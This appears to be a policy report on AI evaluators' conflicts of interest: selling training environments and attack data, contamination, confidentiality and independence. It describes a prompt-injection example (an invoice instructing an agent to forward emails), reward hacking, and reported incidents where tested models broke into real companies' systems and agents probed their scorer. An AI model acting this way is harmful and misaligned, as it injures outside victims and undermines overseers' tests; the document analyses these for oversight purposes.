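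## Selling environments, data and attack tools for training

Besides buying tests of their models, AI developers can buy the materials behind those tests and train the models on them. They have spent heavily on these materials since 2025. Some testing firms now sell them, which makes it harder to trust those firms' judgment of the resulting models.

### How a test becomes a lesson

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a short program called the grader checks whether the model has found the hidden text. An evaluator might run the exercise 20 times and report five successes. A developer can run the same exercise thousands of times and, after each batch, adjust the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and a task packaged for it is called a training environment.

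Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI and found that buyers want much the same qualities in an environment as an evaluator wants in a test. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves, so several people wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The grader also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the work. For example, a model told to fix a bug may look up a later version of the software that already has the fix. One interviewee thought the best people to build environments were probably those who create benchmarks others use.

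Stored attacks are used differently, as training examples. Suppose a red-teamer hides an instruction in an invoice and gets an AI agent to forward a client's emails. A developer can add the invoice to its training data with the right response, which is to process the invoice and ignore the instruction. A filter maker can train its software on the same invoice, labeled as an attack. Failed attacks are useful too, since a filter should catch an attempt whether or not it would have worked on the model.

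### The market for environments

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending seems to have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimated in January that Anthropic was the largest buyer of environments for coding and computer use, spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and that this could grow three to five times during 2026. Even fivefold growth from $30 million would reach only $150 million. The $1 billion may have covered more kinds of work, and neither source's figure comes from Anthropic's accounts. But Wing invests in this market and would gain from making it look large, so its lower estimate seems more believable.

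Barber and Denain collected these prices, taking the website figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

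Developers can afford to pay for high-quality tasks because training on a task costs them more than buying it. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing on each task, so a bad task bought for $200 wastes far more than its price.

The sellers include specialized startups and older companies that used to supply data labeled by people, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. According to The Information, the startup Fleet's annualized revenue grew from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million some months later, and the company was discussing a valuation of about $750 million. Fleet calculates annualized revenue by multiplying its latest quarter by four, so it had earned just over $15 million in that quarter. Investors also continue to fund newer companies. Bespoke Labs, whose backers include people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, raised $40 million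 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato, which simulates whole jobs, raised $16 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

Suppliers can also lose this business quickly. Scale AI earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, but Meta has since mostly absorbed it. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Scale was turning to environments after losing important contracts with Google and OpenAI. Developers are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

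Selling products for training is attractive to an evaluator that needs to grow. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Some evaluators' investors already back companies in this market. Sequoia, which backs Irregular, also owns part of Fleet, and Wing, which co-led Gray Swan's Series A, invested in Bespoke Labs.

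### Which testing firms sell into it

Gray Swan has the best-known stock of attack data. Link counted more than one million attack records in May 2026, and Gray Swan's website has since claimed over three million attempts. The figures probably count different things, because most attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them worked. If that success rate of about 3.2% held for the whole stock, roughly 95,000 of the three million attempts would have succeeded.

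Gray Swan trains its own products on these records and also shares some of them. Several frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sponsored the competition. Each participating developer received the complete data on attacks against its own models and against models with downloadable weights. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received all the data. No public document shows that developers bought the data as a separate product, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the work as a research partnership.

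In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers to sell model builders raw attempt data, datasets for high-risk fields and a steady supply of findings for use in safety training, but it names no buyers. The competitions' prize pools have grown. The one Dziemian and colleagues studied had a pool of $40,000, while Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced in October 2026 that the company and leading laboratories were offering $300,000.

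In May, the bug bounty company Bugcrowd launched a set of environments that train models to find, exploit and repair flaws in real open-source software, with a score at every step (Bugcrowd, 2026). The company claims to have hundreds of thousands of these environments and says that leading makers of language models already use the product, but it doesn't name those customers.

| Firm | What is documented | What is only plausible |
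|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | Sells training environments; says model makers use them | Which developers, and at what price |
| Turing | Markets one set of security tasks for both training and evaluation | That one developer uses it for both |
| Gray Swan | Gave sponsoring developers attack data; offers datasets | A separate sale of data for training |
| Irregular | Says it helps train laboratories' models to be safer | That it supplies environments or data |
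| SpecterOps | Built simulated networks for UK AISI's research | Selling them to developers for training |
| Haize Labs | Recruited staff to build environments for its own agents | Selling environments to laboratories |

Turing's product is the clearest example of one set of tasks being used both to measure AI and to train it. Turing's *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need* advertises 50 tasks, with 30 more each week. SpecterOps (2026) markets its networks as a way of measuring AI. It could easily sell them for training too, but there is no sign that it has. Haize Labs' job advertisement *Applied Researcher* asked for someone to "turn companies into environments", which seems to refer to its agent business.

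METR reported no income from services in 2024, so it can hardly have sold tasks to developers that year.

### Contamination, self-review and capability gain

Contamination means that a model has trained on the test it later takes. A student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without understanding the subject. Contamination makes the score wrong even if everyone is honest, and it can happen without a sale, for example when a developer collects public test questions from the internet.

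Training a model on a hacking test makes it look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add protections it doesn't need. Training it on the attacks in a safeguard test is worse, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, including some that developers received. A model trained on those attacks would already have seen part of the benchmark. Attacks against rivals' closed models would still be new to it, and Gray Swan plans to write new scenarios for each competition because fixed benchmarks go out of date.

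Self-review means that an evaluator grades a model that its own product helped to shape. Even with new questions, the evaluator might hesitate to report that the model learned little, or learned something harmful, because that would reflect badly on what it sold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026), Bugcrowd released its environments alongside ExploitBench, a framework for measuring how well models can develop exploits. If a customer trained a model on the environments and it then did well on ExploitBench, Bugcrowd's own test would help promote its product. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Irregular could face the same problem if it helped train a model whose cyber risks it later assessed.

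Capability gain means that training has made the model better at something dangerous. In this case the score may be accurate and the evaluator impartial. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports that a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on offensive-security tasks, solved 31.9% of test tasks on the first try. This was a record for open-weight models and matched much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the result doesn't show how much such tasks would improve the newest systems. Bugcrowd evidently expects some improvement, since it promises customers more "security-capable" models.

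New questions fix contamination and a different grader fixes self-review, but neither stops a model from gaining capabilities by training on the tasks. A developer can prevent that only by leaving the tasks out of training, though it can limit the harm by controlling who gets access to the model.

### An evaluator sells 80 of its 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has written 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 30 of them. The evaluator sells 80 tasks, chosen at random, to the model's developer and keeps 20 secret. The developer trains the model on the 80. The model then attempts all 100 tasks again and solves 70.

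The rise from 30 to 70 could mean several things, depending on how the model did on the tasks it had never seen.

| Kept tasks solved, of 20 | Sold tasks solved, of 80 | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (30%) | 64 (80%) | It learned the sold tasks and little else |
| 10 (50%) | 60 (75%) | It learned some general skill, but how much is unclear |
| 14 (70%) | 56 (70%) | It became a better hacker |

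Every row adds up to 70, so the overall score doesn't show how the rows differ. An honest report would give the result on the 20 kept tasks separately and not use the other 80 as evidence of general ability.

But 20 tasks can't show much. If the model solves 10, the usual 95% range for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 30% to 70%, which covers both the old score and the new one. If it solves 14, the range is about 48% to 85%. That rules out that it learned nothing general, but leaves open whether it now solves half of such tasks or most of them. With 100 kept tasks, a score of 50 would give a range of about 40% to 60%.

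The tasks the evaluator keeps secret also need to be different enough from the ones it sells. If all 100 use the same simulated company network, a model that has learned its layout will do well on the secret tasks but may still struggle against a real company. The evaluator can safely use the 20 secret tasks only if the developer doesn't keep copies of them when its model takes the test.

In the bottom row of the table, the test is not contaminated, but this is the worst result for the public. The model has gained a skill that criminals could use, and it learned that skill from material the evaluator sold.

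At $200 to $2,000 each, the 80 tasks would bring in $16,000 to $160,000, and an exclusive deal perhaps four or five times as much. The evaluator would then have to write 80 new tasks to restore its test, which could cost most of an ordinary fee. It would do better to sell tasks it was about to retire. This avoids contaminating the current test, provided the new tasks aren't close copies of the old ones, but it doesn't prevent capability gain.

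### What American auditors may not sell

Accounting had a similar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act bars auditors from selling the listed companies they audit eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial information systems. Auditors can still give these clients tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand, and they can sell the forbidden services to companies they don't audit.

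The ban on designing financial systems is the closest parallel. An accountant who audits figures from a system they built is checking their own work, much like a firm that evaluates a model trained on environments it sold. Under the same rule, an evaluator could sell environments to Google or evaluate Google's models, but not both. It could still give Google the attacks that beat Google's model, since those are findings, and auditors tell clients about the errors they find.

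The rule would be much harder to follow in AI. A large accounting firm can turn down consulting work for one client and sell it to thousands of others. Gray Swan works with five large AI developers, so if it sold environments to all of them, it would have almost no frontier models left to evaluate. A listed company also has to replace an auditor that withdraws, while a frontier developer can usually go without an outside evaluator. If a ban forced evaluators to choose, some might choose the larger market, leaving fewer experienced evaluators.

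Researchers have also disagreed about whether consulting fees made audits worse. The accounting rules don't cover capability gain, because a badly designed bookkeeping system doesn't give anyone a new way to attack other people.

### The case for selling

Attack data can make models safer, and withholding it leaves known weaknesses open. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. All 13 models were vulnerable, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so developers can evidently make models much more resistant. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on attack data. Still, developers need at least the attacks that worked on their own models, just as a penetration tester's client needs to know how the tester got in.

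Defenders of environment sales can also argue that customers need realistic tasks. Bugcrowd argues that models trained on synthetic data often struggle with real flaws, and one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments on the market were buggy and useless. Evaluators know how models cheat, so they may write better graders than a hurried startup. Better graders matter for safety because a careless one rewards cheating, and the model may go on cheating outside training. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents were apparently trying to find out how their scorer worked.

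The defense is weakest for offensive hacking. Bugcrowd can say that its environments also teach models to repair flaws, and that a defender needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable. But Bugcrowd describes fixing a flaw as "fundamentally different" from finding it, so a seller could sell only the repair tasks. A seller might also argue that developers would build the same environments themselves, and some would, but Bugcrowd advertises that its product saves them years of work. If that is true, its customers' models are learning to attack software sooner than they otherwise would have.

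### Rules for evaluators that sell

An evaluator could keep a set of tasks that it never sells and report scores only on those. Gray Swan does part of this. It has published its testing kit without most of the attacks and runs the full benchmark for others on request, but it gives developers the attacks on their own models. It could withhold some of those attacks for later tests, but a few weaknesses would then go unreported for a while.

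Separate teams would reduce the problem of self-review. The people who grade a model would not sell to its developer, earn bonuses from those sales or know which tasks the developer had bought. Apollo Research set up a separate product arm when it became a company, though that arm sells monitoring software. None of the firms in the table above has publicly described separating the sale of training material from model evaluation. Separation would be hard to maintain in a firm of 50 people like Irregular, because the few who can write good hacking tasks are probably also the best at judging them.

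*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, protection of audit criteria against gaming, and a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and its auditors. It also proposes an overseer modeled on the board that supervises American accounting firms. These recommendations don't bind evaluators. A similar waiting period could apply to sales, barring an evaluator that supplied material for a model's training from assessing that model or its immediate successor. SecureBio already discloses in each public report whether the developer covered its costs, and METR promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. They could also disclose sales of training material in a sentence or two.

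An evaluator's disclosure can't show whether a test is contaminated, because sellers often don't know how customers use what they buy. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used his company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much to produce examples for the model to imitate. Only the developer knows what the model was trained on, so the developer would have to state in the system card which outside evaluators' tasks and attacks it used in training.

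## Confidentiality, proprietary methods and publication

A tester who finds a new way past a model's safeguards may keep it secret because the developer's contract forbids publication, because criminals could copy it, or because the tester hopes to sell it. Readers of the public report usually can't tell which reason applied. The first two reasons apply to both nonprofits and firms, while the third applies mostly to firms.

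### Three reasons for silence

A developer that gives testers access to an unreleased model reveals what the model can do and roughly when it will come out. Because rivals would like to know both, developers ask venture-funded and nonprofit testers alike to sign non-disclosure agreements. Testers of either kind can avoid these agreements by studying publicly available models, as METR did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

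Some findings are too dangerous to publish even when no contract forbids it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, recommends openness by default. But it advises all evaluators to withhold attack techniques that would help a malicious user and test questions that contain hazardous knowledge. It also suggests sharing different amounts of detail with different readers. The developer may need the whole attack to fix the weakness, government institutes can see sensitive details under safeguards, and the public can still learn how the evaluator built and checked the test.

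ISED also advises evaluators to keep part of any test set private to limit contamination, and a charity has as much reason to do this as a company. The private share may have to be large, since a developer could use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

A tester that wants to protect a product has more reason to hide its method. A company with a program that generates realistic hacking exercises could publish a dozen old exercises without losing sales, but if it published the program, competitors could offer the same service. ISED asks evaluators to explain what they measured and how, including the instructions they gave graders. If a company keeps its grading method secret, clients and the public have to take its scores on trust.

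One way to tell these motives apart is to ask who could inspect the method in confidence. An evaluator that fears misuse could show it to another trustworthy evaluator, but a company that sells the method would be most reluctant to show it to another evaluator, who might be a competitor.

Companies have a commercial incentive to keep their work secret, but they also publish some of it to attract customers and staff. Nonprofits compete too, and may delay sharing data until they have finished their own papers. Charities gain less from permanent secrecy, however, and US tax rules favor sponsored research whose results are published.

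### METR's confidentiality system

Under a policy it described in February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only people on a particular project may see. The policy covers unreleased models, METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Staff mark the level on documents and Slack channels so nobody has to remember it.

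METR applies its strictest confidentiality rules to unreleased models. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model may prompt it or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. Their colleagues aren't supposed to learn which developer made the model, what it can do or when it will be tested.

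The policy also guards against indirect leaks. If a METR researcher tells a journalist that METR hasn't seen four unreleased models but declines to comment on a fifth, the journalist can infer that METR has seen it. METR therefore warns staff that even confirming a lack of access reveals information. It also warns them about meeting names that appear on room-booking screens and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. New employees practice answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

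METR staff may use only public information when they comment on AI developers. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no laboratory is close to a certain ability. This is sensible because such a claim from someone with access to unreleased models would reveal something about those models. But the rules also prevent some of the people best placed to correct a developer's public claims from using what they know.

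METR shares its own tasks, software and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. Its strictest secrecy therefore protects developers rather than its own products. A company could copy nearly all of these precautions, but publishing its methods would be harder if it sold them.

### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how some of this confidential information can reach the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to METR, the companies also shared nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their systems were improving.

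METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose. METR combined those facts with public evidence in a single report on the industry. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after reading their comments.

Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval, so the new terms were a clear improvement. A company with a veto can block a conclusion or delay it until it no longer matters, whereas METR can still publish its judgment if the company can only remove facts, though the evidence may be weaker.

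The companies could also leave the project without public announcement until they approved the release of their information. This option could make the industry look safer than it is. If four of eight participating companies had weak monitoring, and two of those four left after reading METR's private reports, the public report would show weak monitoring at two of six companies, a third instead of half. The four companies in METR's report stayed, but readers can't rule out that another company joined and left.

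Without this option, some companies might have refused to take part. It was a reasonable concession for a first, voluntary attempt, and METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The concession will be harder to justify if METR repeats the exercise, as it tentatively plans to do in late 2026.

Companies could also remove or anonymize their own nonpublic information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also chose to omit some unflattering claims. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgment of which information they didn't need.

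A report can also contain few redactions and still rest on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's risk report about itself. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarized, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published more of them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, it received unredacted internal documents and interviewed key employees. It tried to tell readers which of its conclusions depended on evidence they could not see.

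### What Gray Swan, Irregular and Haize Labs publish

Venture funding has not stopped Gray Swan from publishing findings about its clients' products that some of those clients may have disliked. The study of its prompt-injection competition compares named models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by how often attacks on them succeeded. METR avoided such comparisons in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but it was working with confidential information about internal models, whereas customers could already use Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference therefore doesn't show that Gray Swan is more independent.

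Gray Swan left most of the successful attacks out of its public testing kit. Publishing them would have helped attackers, let developers train on the benchmark, and given away data of a kind that Gray Swan offers to sell. Any one of these reasons would have been enough, so the decision reveals little about the company's motives. But fear of losing sales did not stop it from sharing the attacks in confidence with government institutes.

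Irregular has published its SOLVE scoring system and its papers with RAND and Anthropic, but not the exercises it uses to test frontier models. This makes commercial sense because a scoring system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, while an exercise loses value once developers can train on it. Outsiders can study how SOLVE works, but they can't check Irregular's score for an exercise they haven't seen.

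Haize Labs published research on jailbreaks and released Verdict, an open-source library for building programs that judge a model's answers. Since the sale, Beacon presumably owns the methods Haize kept private and can decide whether outsiders may use them. Other researchers can keep using Verdict regardless. Publishing an evaluator's methods therefore gives the public some protection against losing them in a sale.

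### What developers' contracts allow

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

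One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8. Anthropic said Reuters' report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text, but normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

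Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator, which it did not name, from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses, but if an AI testing contract treats a model's test results as confidential, the developer can in effect veto the report. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that what laboratories regard as trade secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

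The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered only individuals, a large enough evaluator could send different people to each company, but a ban on whole organizations would rule out embedded assessments of several companies at once. Extending an organization-wide ban to ordinary testing would also be a serious problem for Irregular, whose business depends on working for several laboratories.

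Anthropic has since sorted evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Six of its researchers have access close to that of Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic can't block their reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

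Both SecureBio and METR are charities, so their legal form doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may want more control over biology findings because careless publication could help someone make a weapon. But it could protect against this by reserving the right to remove hazardous details, without having to approve the whole report.

Allowing evaluators more freedom as trust grows also gives new ones a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, which will see their early reports while deciding how much freedom to allow. This could affect donor-funded newcomers as much as startups, although startups may also hope for further paid work.

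OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the missing information affects its conclusions.

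Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Information that Apollo never receives won't appear as a redaction in its reports. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which should reveal some of these gaps.

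The arrangements differ even when the same people are involved. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the systems it uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of the researchers' findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. These terms were less open than METR's arrangement for the *Frontier Risk Report* a few months earlier.

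| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | Can the evaluator disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Could remove its own nonpublic information, but not block the report | Yes, though METR noted only the important ones |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Permission required | Not public |
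| METR at Anthropic | Can request removals in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Can request removal of confidential information | Yes, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No public results about internal-only models | Not public |

Even when a contract stops a developer from blocking a report, an evaluator can still worry about being invited back. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They told readers about these edits and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgment while drafting.

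### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the agreement calls an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo finds this in the records it can see, it can report it, subject to OpenAI's redactions. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim.

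The rule has some advantages, since employees may be mistaken and a published remark could identify the person who made it. But employees are the people most likely to point an outsider to a problem that the documents leave out. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint might then say nothing. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

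Employees also had a recent reason to be careful. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

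OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It did not say what the breach was. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

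Both sides could be describing the same events honestly. A researcher might tell METR something because he thinks it is part of his job, while his employer thinks he has gone too far. Outsiders can't judge the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules applied. OpenAI's policy of keeping employment matters private protects the people involved, but it also prevents anyone from checking its explanation.

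The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. Balesni said former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC (2026). He is not a neutral witness, but employees who don't know what they may share have a reason to say less. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. Clear written permission of this kind would also help a developer discipline someone who did leak a secret.

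Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among its four assessors in November, but it agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### Who disclosed the incidents in Irregular's tests

In spring 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in Irregular's environments. The public learned about this in stages.

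| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | Models reach real companies' systems |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents in its own records |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts notifying the three affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account and names Irregular |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
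| By the end of August | Meta's involvement is public |
| September 18 | Google confirms its involvement |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. The two organizations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organizations, so confidentiality also covered victims that had no contract with anyone involved.

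*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. This fits Anthropic's account if Anthropic discovered its own incidents first and Irregular then warned the other three developers. Google therefore knew for about seven weeks before it commented publicly, which it did only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story. Google saw no need for a public statement because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Google also said it had made sure that the three affected companies knew.

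The delay kept readers from seeing the whole pattern, though telling the affected companies was the most urgent duty and they may have preferred to avoid publicity. Constantin argues that four laboratories separately losing control of their models would suggest a problem with the models, while one faulty test environment suggests a problem with a supplier. In August, people trying to judge how dangerous the newest models were could not know how many of the incidents came from that environment.

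Irregular's contracts are not public, so it isn't certain whether Irregular could have told the public itself. It probably could not have named the clients or their unreleased models without permission. But once the affected organizations knew, it could perhaps have announced that its test environment had been at fault and that it had stopped the tests. Even this might have pointed to particular clients, because Irregular works for only a few large developers and lists many of them publicly. METR's staff face the same difficulty when they decline to answer a question about one model.

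Anthropic's post on July 30 weakened that objection, since Irregular's involvement was then public. Irregular could have added that the same fault had affected other customers, without naming them. Its eventual account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, did say that several customers were involved. Irregular explained that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers out of respect for their respective processes". This sounds more like courtesy than a legal ban, although a contract may also have required the wait. Irregular did not date the post. If it appeared before September 18, Irregular had not waited for Google.

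Irregular also had its own reasons to wait. The mistake was embarrassing, and by September investors were discussing a new round at a much higher valuation, though there is no public evidence that the funding affected the timing. A nonprofit in the same position would also have had its reputation and access to protect, and METR has accepted contracts that barred it from even disclosing redactions.

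The UK AI Security Institute was faster to disclose a separate incident in its own tests, which involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It noticed the activity on July 28, told OpenAI on August 3 and published its own account the next day. The institute needs developers' cooperation but doesn't depend on their fees, and as a government body it has to answer for its mistakes in public. As it showed, a tester can disclose a failure without waiting weeks for each client to speak first, at least if its agreements allow it.

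Testing contracts could settle this in advance by letting the tester disclose a security failure in its own systems after a fixed period, without revealing the client's model or the victim's name. Project Zero's usual 90-day period would have made no difference here, since Google confirmed the incidents after about 50 days. With a 30-day limit, Irregular could have told the public by the end of August that another client was involved.

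## What independence from the developer requires

An evaluator with the right to publish can still depend on the developer it tests. The developer may have chosen it because it was lenient with other developers, or may have shown it only one harmless model. The evaluator's parent company may be hoping for a much larger contract with the same developer. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

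### Five ways to depend on a developer

Payment is the most familiar form of dependence on a developer. It includes fees, free tokens and company money that arrives through a shared fund. Developers usually say that their fees do not depend on the result. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, one developer acknowledges paying some private consultants but says that payment was not conditional on their findings. The hope of another contract can still compromise an evaluator's independence.

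How an evaluator is chosen matters even if nobody pays it. Suppose ten honest evaluators could examine a model, and three of them would conclude that it wasn't ready for release. A developer that picked one at random would have a 30% chance of hearing a warning, but one that knew their reputations could avoid the warning by choosing from the other seven. Accountants call this practice opinion shopping.

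An evaluation's scope covers which models, periods and questions the evaluator may examine, and what it may see. An evaluator hired to test whether a chatbot gives out weapons recipes can't report that agents inside the company have been switching off their monitoring.

An evaluator may earn more from a developer's other business than from testing its models. If it earns $300,000 for testing a model and $3 million from selling the same developer something else, a report that offends the developer puts both sums at risk.

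Individual evaluators may have personal interests in the developer, such as owning shares, being married to a shareholder, or wanting a job there. Even a charity that refuses developers' money can't assume that its staff have no such interests.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators use. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard in December 2025. The standard's main requirement on control is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A separate requirement is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".

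AEF-1 forbids control but mostly relies on disclosure for lesser ties. It leaves room for argument about when a fee amounts to control. A developer that provides 5% of an evaluator's income clearly doesn't control it, and one that provides 90% probably does, but many cases would fall in between.

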